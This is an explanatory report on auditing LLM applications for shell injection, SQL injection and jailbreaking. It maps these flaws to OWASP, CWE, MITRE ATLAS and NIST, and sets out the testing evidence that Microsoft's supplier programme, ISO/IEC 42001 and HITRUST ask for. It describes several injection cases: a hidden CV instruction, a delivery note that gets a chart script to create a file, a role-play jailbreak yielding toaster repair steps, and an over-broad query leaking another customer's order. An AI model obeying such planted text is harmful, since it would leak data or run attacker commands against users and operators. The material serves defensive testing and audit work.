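# Audit evidence for LLM vulnerabilities: shell injection, SQL injection and subversion of safety guidelines

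## How model output becomes a command, and what an auditor needs to see

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by predicting one small piece at a time. An LLM application is software that sends text to such a model and uses the reply, often to call tools that can search a database, run a script or send an email. Customers, certifiers and regulators ask organisations that build these applications to show that they have tested for known vulnerabilities and fixed what they found.

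In shell injection, an attacker gets a computer to run operating-system commands the attacker has chosen. SQL injection does the same with database queries, which are usually written in SQL. Safety guideline subversion, usually called jailbreaking, means making a model produce content or take actions that its developer's or operator's written rules forbid. Shell injection and SQL injection are much older than language models and familiar to web developers, but an LLM application gives attackers a new way to get their text to the shell or database.

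### From assembled text to executed command

An application usually combines a user's question with other text before sending it to the model. The combined text begins with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions that describe the model's job and its limits. The user's message follows, usually along with the earlier part of the conversation. Many applications also search a document store or the web for relevant passages and add those. The model receives all of this as one continuous text.

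NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many of the security weaknesses of LLM applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so anyone who controls some of the data can put instructions in it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, adds that inside the model there is no "data" or "instruction", only a next piece of text to predict. Developers can mark off the pasted material with tags, which makes an attack harder but doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions inside the tags.

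Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it arrives in a document, a web page or a tool's output. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate never accesses the recruiter's system. NIST points out that in indirect injection, the user is often the victim.

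The model's reply is also text, and it has no effect until the application passes it on. The place where the application executes or interprets the reply is called a sink, such as a shell (the program that runs typed operating-system commands), a code interpreter or a database connection. Some applications run the model in a loop, as an agent, and include the result of each tool call in the next input. An attacker can then leave a sentence in a database field that influences a command the application runs a week later.

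Microsoft (2026) showed that a single prompt can make an agent launch a program on the machine where it runs. Its researchers built a small test agent on Semantic Kernel, the company's own agent framework, and got it to open the calculator, which they chose because it is harmless and its launch can't be mistaken for normal behaviour. They blamed the framework and its tools, which acted on the model's output without adequate checks, rather than the model, whose job is to turn language into tool calls. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. The researchers advise developers to treat every tool parameter the model can influence as if the attacker had written it. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from the open security project OWASP, gives similar advice: treat the model as any other user. SC Media reports that prompt injection is again first on OWASP's 2026 list of LLM risks.

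### Where the three classes differ

In an LLM application, shell injection happens when model output reaches a shell or a function that runs text as code. Running code counts because an attacker who can do that on a server can usually run shell commands there too.

The standard remedy for SQL injection, the parameterised query, suits only some designs. The developer fixes the wording of the query in advance and leaves gaps for values, and the database never treats those values as instructions. This works well when the model supplies a value, such as an order number. When the model writes the whole query, there is no fixed wording to protect, so safety depends on which queries the application refuses to pass on and what the database account has permission to do. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre therefore tells developers not to execute model-written SQL directly. Harm does not require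 an attacker. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a chat feature to delete all the tables, the model writes the query, and the application runs it.

Safety guidelines can be subverted without any sink, because the reply itself may be the breach. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) makes roughly the same distinction, sorting the results of attacks into security impacts, such as stolen data, and safety impacts, such as hate speech or other harmful content.

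Injection flaws and safety guideline subversion need repairs in different places. With shell and SQL injection, application code executes untrusted output, and ordinary software can prevent that whatever the model writes. A developer can remove the sink, isolate it or cut its permissions. With safety guideline subversion, the model breaks a written rule, and the developer has to rely on further training, better instructions and filters on inputs and outputs. These measures make a breach less likely but don't rule it out. Permissions can rule it out only when the rule forbids an action, such as issuing a refund.

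Attackers can use prompt injection to exploit all three classes of vulnerability. David C thinks it may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection, and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. Nobody can verify a claim that prompt injection has been eliminated, but an auditor can check in an afternoon that the assistant's database account cannot delete records.

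### An order-support assistant

A hypothetical online shop sells household appliances and runs an assistant for its customers. The assistant writes SQL queries against the orders database to answer questions about deliveries. It also writes and runs short scripts to chart a year's spending for customers who want to see it. One rule in its written content policy forbids repair instructions for anything that plugs into the mains.

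The shop's testers look for failures with canaries, which are harmless markers that show an attack worked if they are read or created. To test for SQL injection, they add an order for a yellow kettle to the database under a made-up customer's name. A tester then signs in as another customer, claims to be a manager and asks for that order. The model writes a query without the condition that limits results to the signed-in customer. The application runs the query under a database account that can read the whole table, and the kettle order appears in the reply.

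The test for shell injection is indirect. The testers put a sentence in an order's delivery note asking that any chart script also create an empty file with a certain name. Later, a tester posing as an ordinary customer asks for a spending chart. The application fetches the orders with their notes, the model writes a script that draws the chart and creates the file, and the interpreter runs it. The chart looks normal, so the tester has to check the server's disk to find the file.

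To test the content policy, a tester invents a repair class, asks the assistant to play its teacher and then asks about a toaster. The assistant explains which screws to undo. This breaks the policy, even though no code has run and no records have leaked.

Someone has to read that last reply and compare it with the policy, whereas the other two tests only require checking whether the file exists and whether the kettle is in the reply. Had the assistant said only that most toasters open from below, two reviewers might well have disagreed about whether that counts as a repair instruction. If the content policy also forbids showing one customer another's orders, the kettle incident breaks both the policy and the database's limits. Bullwinkel and colleagues record the weakness and the impact of an attack as separate items. Doing the same here helps because the shop can see from the weakness (an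 account with too much access) what to repair.

### What the auditor compares with what

An audit starts from a criterion, the written requirement the auditor judges against. Under ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), criteria can come from published standards, laws or the organisation's own policies. A criterion for the shop might read, "The assistant shows customers only their own orders." A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm. Audit evidence is the records, observations and test results that support the auditor's conclusion about whether the criterion is met.

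Suppose the shop's control is a read-only database account. It stops anyone deleting orders through the assistant, but it doesn't stop one customer reading another's orders. Its design is therefore faulty under this criterion, and evidence that it ran without interruption doesn't change that. The shop replaces it with an account that can read only the signed-in customer's rows. The design is now sound, so the auditor turns to operating effectiveness, which is whether the control worked over a period. An engineer might have switched back to the old account during an outage in March and left it in place for nine days. A history of configuration changes would reveal this, but a test in June would not.

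Reviewers often begin by asking the development team questions. In University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions*, the university's security staff ask what dangerous actions the LLM can perform, which unauthorised actions the team tests before each release, and who reviews the logs and when. These are good questions, but PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the board that oversees audits of US public companies, states that asking a company's staff is not enough by itself to support a conclusion about whether a control is effective. The auditor also has to inspect records, watch the process, or independently repeat the control or test, which auditors call reperformance. The PCAOB wrote the standard for financial audits, and it does not bind someone who reviews a chatbot, but its concepts carry over with little change.

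Evidence has to be relevant, and according to the PCAOB, its relevance depends on what the test was designed to examine, when it took place and how much detail it gives. A model supplier's report on jailbreak tests is irrelevant to the shop's database permissions. A test from January provides little evidence about a model the shop adopted in May.

Evidence also has to be reliable. Auditors put more weight on evidence they obtain directly than on what they get second-hand, more on a knowledgeable independent source than on the company alone, and more on originals than on copies. They can use material the company produced once they have tested its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them. The shop's query log is material of this kind, so before relying on it, a sensible auditor sends the assistant a few questions and checks that each resulting query appears in the log.

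Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence, and the auditor needs more of it when the risk is higher. The US Government Accountability Office's *Requirements* on evidence for government auditors add that stronger evidence may allow the auditor to use less of it. But PCAOB warns that collecting more evidence of the same poor type cannot make up for its quality, so fifty screenshots of a model refusing requests cannot replace checking the account's permissions.

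An auditor can rarely check everything, though software sometimes makes it possible. If the assistant sent 40,000 queries last quarter, a script could check every one for the missing customer condition. Otherwise the auditor might draw a sample or pick out suspicious cases, such as queries that returned more than a hundred rows. A properly drawn sample can support a conclusion about all 40,000 queries, but hand-picked cases can't, and the PCAOB doesn't allow auditors to project results from them. Attack tests are more like hand-picked cases, because testers choose attacks they expect to work. If 3 of 200 attempts reach a goal defined in advance, the attack success rate is 1.5% for those attempts, but that rate can't be used to estimate how often next month's attackers will succeed.

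### Who vouches, and who attacks

Some terms for assessments indicate who vouches for the conclusion and others describe the testing method, but people use them as if they were levels on a single scale.

Self-attestation is an organisation's own declaration that it meets a criterion. It may rest on a careful internal audit, which ISO calls a first-party audit, or on very little evidence. In an independent assessment, people with no stake in the result examine the evidence and reach their own conclusion. ISO calls a customer's audit of a supplier a second-party audit, because the customer is outside the supplier but has its own interests. Certification is a third-party audit in which a separate body checks the organisation against a published standard and issues a certificate. Readers of a certificate need to know what the standard covers, since a standard for company risk management does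 not require anyone to test a particular chatbot by attacking it.

Either the organisation's own staff or outsiders can carry out penetration testing and red teaming. In a penetration test, testers try with permission to break into a system within an agreed scope, and report the weaknesses that let them in. In red teaming, testers probe a system as attackers would, and with AI systems they usually test for harmful content as well as break-ins. The two methods overlap and suppliers use the names loosely, so an auditor learns more from the scope in the report than from its title.

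Drawing on more than 80 operations at Microsoft, Bullwinkel and colleagues argue for testing the whole application. In one operation, their team used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A test of the model alone would have missed this attack because the functions and data were in the application. Their red team identifies risks but leaves fixing them to the product teams, so a red-team report is evidence that a problem existed on a certain date. An auditor needs a later test to confirm that the problem is gone.

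Red teaming also differs from benchmarking, which scores a system's replies to a fixed set of test inputs. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore government agency, recommends benchmarks for comparison against reference points and red teaming to find blind spots. IMDA asks organisations to set their pass mark before they test. It does not set one pass mark for all applications, because a medical tool and a general enquiry desk need different levels of accuracy. The shop would have to decide in advance how many toaster answers in a thousand it can accept, and write down why.

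## Which vulnerability classes the reference lists name

Before the shop can set a pass mark, it has to agree with its assessor on which weaknesses to test for. Assessors usually choose these from published lists, and the best known for LLM applications is the OWASP Top 10. Respan, a company that sells testing tools for these applications, points out that OWASP offers its documents as guidance and is neither a regulator nor a standards body. Auditors and large customers still treat the documents as a baseline.

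MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains two other lists. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues mistakes in software, and ATLAS catalogues techniques that attackers use against AI systems. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning sorts attacks on AI partly by the attacker's goal. A single failed test can belong in all of these lists, sometimes under several entries in each.

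### The OWASP list of August 2026

OWASP (2026) dates the current edition August 3 and says hundreds of AI security experts developed it. The table lists all ten risks in order. Their rankings in the earlier editions come from a comparison by Respan.

| 2026 | Risk | What it covers | 2025 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 | 1 |
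| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaching people with no right to it | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | More tools, permissions or freedom to act than the job needs | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Faulty or doctored models, add-ons, data and software from outside | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Corrupt training or reference data, including hidden triggers | 4 | 3, as training data poisoning |
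| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs, interrupts the service or lets someone copy the model | 10 | 4 and 10, as model denial of service and model theft |
| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong but credible output that people or software act on | 9 | 9, as overreliance |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of the system prompt, tool descriptions and other text not meant for users | 7, as system prompt leakage | – |
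| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the similarity search that selects passages for the model | 8 | – |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Passing model output to another component without adequate checks | 5 | 2, as insecure output handling |

The 2026 edition kept all ten categories from 2025, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes, but changed the ranking of eight. OWASP fitted newer dangers into existing entries, so instructions hidden in an image now come under prompt injection. Insecure plugin design, a category in 2023, has had no entry of its own since 2025. Excessive agency now covers what a tool may do, and supply chain covers where the tool came from.

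Improper output handling and excessive agency both matter for shell and SQL injection. Improper output handling has fallen in the rankings with every revision, from second to fifth to tenth, while excessive agency has risen from eighth to sixth to third.

The new order makes old test reports easy to misread, because OWASP numbers each entry by its rank. LLM05 meant improper output handling in 2025 and means data and model poisoning in the 2026 edition. If the shop's January report reads "LLM05: passed", a customer who opens it in December may conclude that the shop tested for poisoned data. Writing LLM05:2025 avoids this. Checking more than one page also helps confirm which edition is current. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, part of a Taiwanese series on LLM security, found that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on August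 12. The new edition had by then been on another page of the same site for at least a week.

### Where the three classes fall

Shell and SQL injection both come under improper output handling. The first example in OWASP's 2025 entry is model output passed directly to a system shell or a function such as exec or eval, which run text as code. Another is model-written SQL that an application executes without parameterisation.

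According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide from a web security vendor, the 2026 entry now also covers terminals and code editors that act on control characters in the model's output, and chat windows that automatically fetch any web address in a reply, which an attacker can use to send data out. Respan adds that the entry now includes insecure code written by coding assistants.

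If the model can use tools, excessive agency also applies, whatever caused the model to misbehave. Respan lists its root causes as unnecessary functions, unnecessary permissions and too much freedom to act without approval. A typical case is an integration that only needs to read data but signs in with an account that can also update and delete it. As a remedy, the application should keep the credentials in trusted code and run a fixed policy check before each privileged action.

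The shop's kettle test should be listed under both numbers. The application ran the model's query without checking that it was limited to the signed-in customer, which is improper output handling. The database account could read every customer's orders, which is excessive agency. Fixing either problem would have kept the kettle out of the reply, but a developer would probably add the query check and a database administrator would restrict the account, so the shop should track the two fixes separately.

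Prompt injection may be a third label for the same event. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from the Japanese IT services company NTTデータ先端技術, quotes an example from OWASP's new prompt injection entry. An attacker plants text in a support ticket or feedback form, and a model with more access than the attacker reads it and copies out entire databases. The sentence in the shop's delivery note works the same way.

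A diagram in the 2026 edition arranges the ten risks in rings. Eric describes the outer ring as the ways in and the centre as the eventual harm. The middle ring holds the amplifiers, including excessive agency and improper output handling, which turn a successful injection into stolen data or a dangerous action. Amplifiers can occasionally be a way in too, e.g. when an attacker has already compromised one of the agent's tools. The ten entries are therefore often stages of one attack, which makes it hard to rank them meaningfully against each other.

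OWASP defines prompt injection broadly enough to include safety guideline subversion. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives the definition, under which the input can come from an attacker or a legitimate user and the results include harmful content. The toaster conversation fits this definition, even though nobody hid an instruction in a document. OWASP's 2025 edition already treated jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

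Attacks on the model's training are an exception. OWASP classifies further training meant to strip out a model's safety behaviour as data and model poisoning. The shop would have to consider this if it downloaded a modified model from a public site.

None of the ten entries in the OWASP list is about harmful content as such. An assessor using the list can establish that the shop tested whether inputs change the model's behaviour, but needs the shop's own content policy to determine which replies count as failures.

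### How OWASP made the 2026 ranking

Practitioners' votes alone decided the order of the earlier editions. For 2026 the project also gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. ReversingLabs reports that the project built classifiers to sort the incidents, and that 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to sort. The community vote counts for about 75% of the ranking and the incidents for about 25%. Respan says the project kept the incidents' weight low so that one year of imperfect data could not overturn the consensus.

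Steve Wilson, who founded the list, describes the exercise in OWASP (2026) as testing the community's expertise against real incidents. Wilson is also an executive at the security company Exabeam. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...* (Constantin, 2026) advises readers of Wilson's column on the new list to keep both roles in mind.

Excessive agency ranked similarly in the vote and the incident record, which explains much of its rise. Misinformation finished seventh because voters ranked it near the bottom, while it was near the top in the incident record. Prompt injection won the vote but would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone.

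If OWASP had averaged the two rankings, weighting the vote at 0.75 and the incidents at 0.25, prompt injection would probably not have come first. It ranked first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incidents, so its score would be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, behind any risk that came second or third in both. Sensitive information disclosure looks like such a risk, since Infosecurity Magazine reports that its two rankings closely agree. OWASP presumably combined scores of some kind instead, which would let a large lead in the vote make up for a low number of incidents. Either way, a risk's place on this list mostly reflects how much practitioners worry about it.

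### What tenth place means for an audit

For an application that runs model-written code or queries, it would be a mistake to spend a three-day assessment on the vulnerability classes at the top of the list.

A ranking only compares risks with each other. Improper output handling could cause twice as much damage as last year and still rank tenth if the other nine risks had grown too. Invicti argues that it fell in the ranking because the risks above it became more urgent, not because it became less dangerous. The ranking doesn't prove this, nor does it show that model output has become safer to execute.

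The incident data also depend on what people discover and publish. Vulnerability databases mostly cover products that other people install. If the shop found a shell injection in its own assistant, it would probably fix it without reporting it, and no public database would record it.

OWASP makes this kind of allowance for prompt injection, arguing in a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may well be true, but a low count could also mean that attacks seldom succeed or that victims don't notice them. And if strong defences are a reason to distrust a low count for prompt injection, they are also a reason to distrust one for SQL injection, which web developers have been defending against for more than two decades.

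Reporting bias can make injection flaws look either rarer or more common. A shell injection in a published framework has a version number and a patch, so it is easy to record in a vulnerability database, whereas a successful jailbreak rarely gets an entry. Moving improper output handling up a few places would therefore not be enough to correct the ranking.

Counts also depend on what qualifies as an incident and how many labels it gets. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a volunteer dataset separate from OWASP's corpus, includes published vulnerabilities and researchers' demonstrations as well as real breaches. It has an entry for each type of probe in a vulnerability scanner, and one record can carry several OWASP numbers. Claw Times reports that OWASP's own round-up of incidents from early 2026 also lists a single breach under excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure and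 an entry in the separate list for agents.

Shell injection doesn't have a rank of its own. If a planted instruction makes an agent run a shell command through a tool with too many permissions, a classifier could count the incident towards first, third or tenth place. Some of the fall in improper output handling may therefore come from filing similar incidents under excessive agency.

Severity is a better guide for the audit. An attacker who can run commands on a server can often read the application's passwords, alter its data and try to reach other machines. One such attack could harm the shop more than a thousand wrong answers about delivery dates would. A canary test for command execution also takes little effort.

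Respan recommends going through all ten entries and naming the feature that makes each one reachable. The shop's assistant has a database connection and a code interpreter, so improper output handling is in scope whatever its rank. If a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours has neither, its assessor can leave out shell and SQL injection and record why, but should still check how the customer's browser displays the replies, because the browser could run code contained in them. Respan adds that the report should list any category nobody tested as untested, never as a pass.

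### Matching findings to the other lists

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, on December 9, 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. The LLM list covers the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts through tools, keeps memories between sessions and triggers events elsewhere. Many incidents fall on the boundary between the two lists, and OWASP advises reading both.

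Shell injection usually belongs under ASI05 (unexpected code execution). SQL injection fits ASI02 (tool misuse and exploitation), and also ASI03 (identity and privilege abuse) if the agent's account has too much access. Subversion of safety guidelines fits ASI01 (agent goal hijack) when the input changes what an agent sets out to do. The toaster answer doesn't fit well on the agentic list because the assistant took no action.

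An appendix to the 2026 LLM edition maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks. Invicti says these include CWE, ATLAS and the agentic list, and that OWASP tied each mapping to a particular version. The appendix covers two NIST documents but not NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy, so assessors have to match findings to that taxonomy themselves.

The older CWE entries are the most useful for injection flaws. CWE-78 is operating-system command injection, CWE-77 covers command injection more broadly, and CWE-89 is SQL injection. CWE-94, code injection, fits the shop's chart script because the attacker influenced a program that the application then ran. The kettle case also fits CWE-862, missing authorisation.

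CWE also has newer entries for language models. CWE-1426 covers inadequate validation of a generative model's output. Developers can learn little from this entry alone about what to repair, so an assessor should add the older CWE number that identifies the sink. CWE-1427 covers applications that build prompts in which the model can't distinguish users' text from the developer's instructions. It fits jailbreaking only partly, because a model may break its rules however carefully the developer builds the prompt. In that case the weakness is in the model's training, whereas CWE mainly catalogues faults in code and design.

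ATLAS lists prompt injection (AML.T0051) and jailbreaking (AML.T0054) separately, while OWASP combines them. ATLAS divides prompt injection into direct (.000) and indirect (.001) attacks. Because ATLAS describes the steps of an attack, a shell injection needs at least two numbers, one for how the attacker got in and one for what followed. The second could be AML.T0050, the use of a command or scripting interpreter, or AML.T0053, the use of an agent's tools.

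Of the reference lists, NIST's 2025 taxonomy covers shell and SQL injection least directly, because it classifies attacks on AI systems and treats damage to connected software as a consequence. It lists direct prompt injection as NISTAML.018 and indirect prompt injection as NISTAML.015. Theft of database records can also come under NISTAML.039 (compromising connected resources). Jailbreaking is a direct attack whose objective is misuse (NISTAML.04).

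The table gives the usual identifiers for each class. A particular finding may need only some of them.

| Class | OWASP LLM list, 2026 | OWASP LLM list, 2025 | OWASP agentic list | CWE | MITRE ATLAS | NIST taxonomy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell injection | LLM10; LLM03 if the model holds tools; LLM01 if prompt injection was the way in | LLM05; LLM06; LLM01 | ASI05; ASI02 | CWE-77, CWE-78, CWE-94; CWE-1426 | AML.T0050, AML.T0053; AML.T0051 | NISTAML.015 or .018; .039 |
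| SQL injection | LLM10; LLM03 if the model holds tools; LLM01 if prompt injection was the way in | LLM05; LLM06; LLM01 | ASI02; ASI03 | CWE-89; CWE-862; CWE-1426 | AML.T0053; AML.T0051 | NISTAML.015 or .018; .039 |
| Safety guideline subversion | LLM01; LLM05 if the attack is on training | LLM01; LLM04 | ASI01, if an agent's goal changes | CWE-1427, in part | AML.T0054; AML.T0051 | NISTAML.018; .04 |

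## What supplier programmes, certifications and laws require as proof of testing

An OWASP or CWE number gives the shop and its assessor a common name for a weakness. The contracts the shop signs, the certificates it wants and the laws that apply to it determine whether it has to test for that weakness and what it has to show afterwards. These requirements are recent and change quickly. For example, Microsoft began requiring red teaming from its AI suppliers in 2024 and had stopped by April 2026.

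### Microsoft's red-teaming rule

If the shop licensed its assistant to Microsoft for an online staff store, the shop would have to meet Microsoft's Supplier Data Protection Requirements. According to *SSPA*, the web page of Microsoft's supplier assurance programme, these apply to suppliers anywhere in the world that handle Microsoft's personal or confidential data or use AI systems in their work for it. A new supplier can't start work until it has completed the first round of checks.

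Microsoft (2024) added a section on AI systems, Section K, with 18 items to version 10 of its supplier requirements. Item 57 required suppliers to have their AI systems red teamed and to address vulnerabilities before deployment. As evidence, Microsoft asked for documentation that a red-teaming process existed and that the supplier had addressed the vulnerabilities.

Item 57 named no vulnerabilities, set no interval or pass mark, and did not require testers from outside the company. Microsoft's definition of red teaming was broad enough to cover a month's work by specialists or an afternoon's work by two developers. The evidence column did not mention a test report. A supplier could plausibly have satisfied an assessor with a written procedure and a list of closed tickets, without showing which attacks the testers tried.

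Item 65 was more specific about threats. It required suppliers to document their mitigations for well-known AI risks, and gave jailbreaks, data poisoning and prompt extraction (getting a model to reveal its instructions) as examples. Such documentation is evidence that a defence exists, but not that anyone has tried to break it.

Microsoft kept the red teaming requirement in the next revision, as item 54. *Microsoft DPR v11* (2025), by Schellman, an audit firm that assesses Microsoft's suppliers, lists the five requirements that Microsoft dropped in April 2025, and red teaming is not among them. A year later Microsoft removed the red teaming item, along with items on responsible AI programmes and on demographic groups that a system might serve badly, according to Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026).

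The documents for version 12 confirm this. Microsoft (2026) still defines red teaming at the front of the Simplified Chinese edition, but no requirement uses the term. The English form for assessors, Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026), lists 13 items on AI systems, none about red teaming. The old item on mitigations is now item 60, with the same three examples.

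Microsoft doesn't explain why it removed the red-teaming requirement in either the version 12 requirements or the accompanying programme guide. Sefchick (2026), in *Microsoft DPR Version 12 Updates*, interprets this as a shift from a single testing expectation to broader accountability for how a system operates. Sefchick works for a firm that assesses Microsoft's suppliers and doesn't cite Microsoft for this interpretation. Microsoft may instead have been consolidating the list, since version 12 merged several overlapping items and cut the total from 67 to 63. Schellman thinks this is why the separate item on responsible AI programmes was removed. Consolidation is a weaker explanation for removing the red-teaming requirement, because no other item required suppliers to attack their own systems.

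Under item 57 of version 12, which now deals with risk assessment, suppliers must still keep evidence of testing, monitoring and yearly maintenance. They must log system failures and reported misuse, show what they did about them, and have a process for reproducing failures. Suppliers that write software for Microsoft must also scan their code for obvious defects. A scanner could well detect a line that passes model output straight to a shell. It would be less likely to detect the missing customer condition in the kettle query, because the model generates that query each time and it never appears in the source code.

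Section K does not mention shell injection or SQL injection in version 10 or version 12, so a supplier whose assistant writes database queries can complete every AI item without using either term.

### How Microsoft checks a supplier's answers

Each enrolled supplier declares its compliance once a year, within 90 days of Microsoft's request. Someone with authority to sign for the company submits the declaration. If the supplier misses the deadline, its status turns from green to red and it can't receive new purchase orders for work the programme covers.

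Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) also requires outside assurance from AI suppliers, both "publishers", which develop or control an AI system, and "deployers", which install or run one. Either can choose between an independent assessment against Section K and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

Under Microsoft's template, independent assessors validate the supplier's own answers and do not decide which requirements apply. If the supplier has answered "compliant", the assessor collects the evidence that Microsoft lists beside the requirement. For item 60, that includes a document describing the mitigations against jailbreaks. The assessor can ask to see a jailbreak attempted, but the template does not make this a condition of signing.

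The template permits four answers: compliant, local legal conflict, contractual conflict and does not apply. It has no non-compliant option because the supplier must correct every failure before submitting the assessor's letter. Assessors note any discrepancies in a remarks column, which is the first place to look for problems found during the assessment. They also agree to give Microsoft their internal testing papers on request. Those papers would be much stronger evidence than the letter because they should show what the assessor inspected.

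The supplier chooses and pays the assessor. Microsoft accepts people affiliated with the main accountancy bodies, certified ISO auditors, and holders of certifications from privacy and security associations, provided they have enough technical training for the work. These assessors should be good at judging whether a record is genuine and complete, but none of the credentials shows that its holder could get a model to write a harmful script. The technical testing therefore has to come from somewhere else, and Section K no longer specifies where because the red-teaming item was removed.

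### When an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate replaces the assessment

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and processes by which an organisation governs its AI. Adoption is voluntary unless a customer requires it. A certification body audits the organisation, normally on a three-year cycle with a surveillance audit each year. The auditor examines how the organisation runs its AI work and looks at individual products mostly as samples of that work.

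Microsoft accepts an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because it considers the standard a close match for Section K. Schellman's *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements* compares the 18 Section K items in version 10 with the standard and finds a counterpart for every one except red teaming. Schellman also issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate this gap.

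In a footnote, Schellman points to places where red teaming would still be useful. An organisation has to assess the risks and impacts of its AI systems, and red-team results would improve that assessment. Control A.6.2.5 requires the organisation to have a deployment plan and to meet appropriate requirements before deployment. A good plan would include technical vulnerabilities in those requirements. Control A.6.2.4 requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems. The shop's auditor would expect to see red-team results if the shop had included red teaming in that procedure, but would have no specific control to cite against the shop if it had included only a test of how accurately the assistant reports delivery dates.

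Under version 10, a supplier that took the certificate route therefore declared in its self-attestation that it did red teaming, but an outsider may never have checked this. The ISO auditor used a standard that did not require red teaming, and the certificate replaced the assessor who would have used Microsoft's standard. Microsoft could still ask for the documents itself.

Version 10 had a "sensitive use" category for AI that could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, injure them or threaten human rights. Schellman reports that suppliers of such systems had to hold the certificate and could not choose the independent assessment. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2025) kept this requirement under version 11 and listed credit scoring and medical diagnosis as examples of sensitive use. Version 12 no longer has the category, and any AI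 supplier can choose either route.

Removing the red-teaming item also closed the gap on paper, because the certificate no longer has to cover it. Schellman matches the jailbreak item to three controls, A.6.2.7, A.8.2 and A.8.5, which deal with technical documentation and with information for users and other interested parties. An auditor who applies these controls checks that the organisation documents its system properly, but doesn't have to establish that a mitigation works.

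A customer who receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in place of an assessment should also ask for the statement of applicability and the latest adversarial test report. The certificate's scope shows whether it covers the product in question. The statement of applicability, which the standard requires, lists the controls the organisation has adopted and its reasons for leaving any out. The customer needs the test report for evidence about injection or jailbreaks, but there may not be one.

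### HITRUST's testing requirement

The criteria of HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, cover testing in much more detail. HITRUST offers an AI security certification to organisations that provide AI applications or platforms, but not to companies that only use someone else's system. In one of its scenarios, a job board whose staff paste CVs into a chatbot by hand doesn't qualify, because it has an AI-assisted process but no AI system of its own.

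The certification adds as many as 44 requirements to one of HITRUST's general security assessments and can't be obtained separately. Of these, 41 apply to generative models, and the other three apply if confidential data is used in the model's training or in the documents added to its prompts. The shop's assistant reads customers' orders, so it would probably have to meet all 44. The smallest general assessment also has 44 requirements, which would bring the total to 88. The certificate lasts two years with the most thorough general assessment and one year with either of the two lighter ones.

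HITRUST's draft testing requirement calls for security assessments of the AI system before the organisation deploys a new model, before it deploys new or significantly changed infrastructure, and at least once a year after that. The organisation must then take any measures the results show are needed. Linking assessments to changes is useful because, if the shop tested in January and adopted a new model in May, a purely annual rule would let it wait until the following January to test again. HITRUST's rule would require a test before the new model went live.

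Under the draft, an assessor should look for a policy and a procedure, then sample security reports to confirm that the tests took place on schedule and that the organisation acted on the findings. The assessor also checks whether the organisation measures how well its testing programme works and whether it has a process for treating the risks it identifies. This comes much closer to testing operating effectiveness than Microsoft's item 57 did, because a procedure without dated reports would fail the sample check.

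HITRUST lists red teaming and penetration testing only as examples of a security assessment, so an organisation can meet the requirement without doing either. It doesn't have to use outside testers. HITRUST also allows some control deficiencies, so an organisation can earn the certificate without fully implementing every requirement. A customer who cares about this requirement should ask how the organisation scored on it.

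HITRUST lets an organisation inherit its AI provider's assessed results for some requirements if the provider takes part in the scheme, so it is also worth asking which results were inherited. Of the 44 requirements, 21 can be inherited partially and four fully, or 57% in all. Inheritance is reasonable for the encryption of a hosted model's files, but the provider cannot know what the shop's database account is allowed to read.

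HITRUST's list of 13 threats includes prompt injection, excessive agency and harmful code generation. It does not list shell injection or SQL injection separately, but another requirement covers output encoding, which neutralises characters that another program might treat as instructions. An organisation must identify the threats to its system at least twice a year and record each one in a register with the component it affects. A careful assessor could use the register to bring SQL injection into scope. If the shop's assistant has a database connection and the register has no entry for it, the register is incomplete.

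HITRUST expects assessment teams to understand AI systems and how people attack them, but its working group recommended no particular AI certification because the subject was too new. A team without experience of AI assessments can put a letter on file explaining how it made up for this, for example through training.

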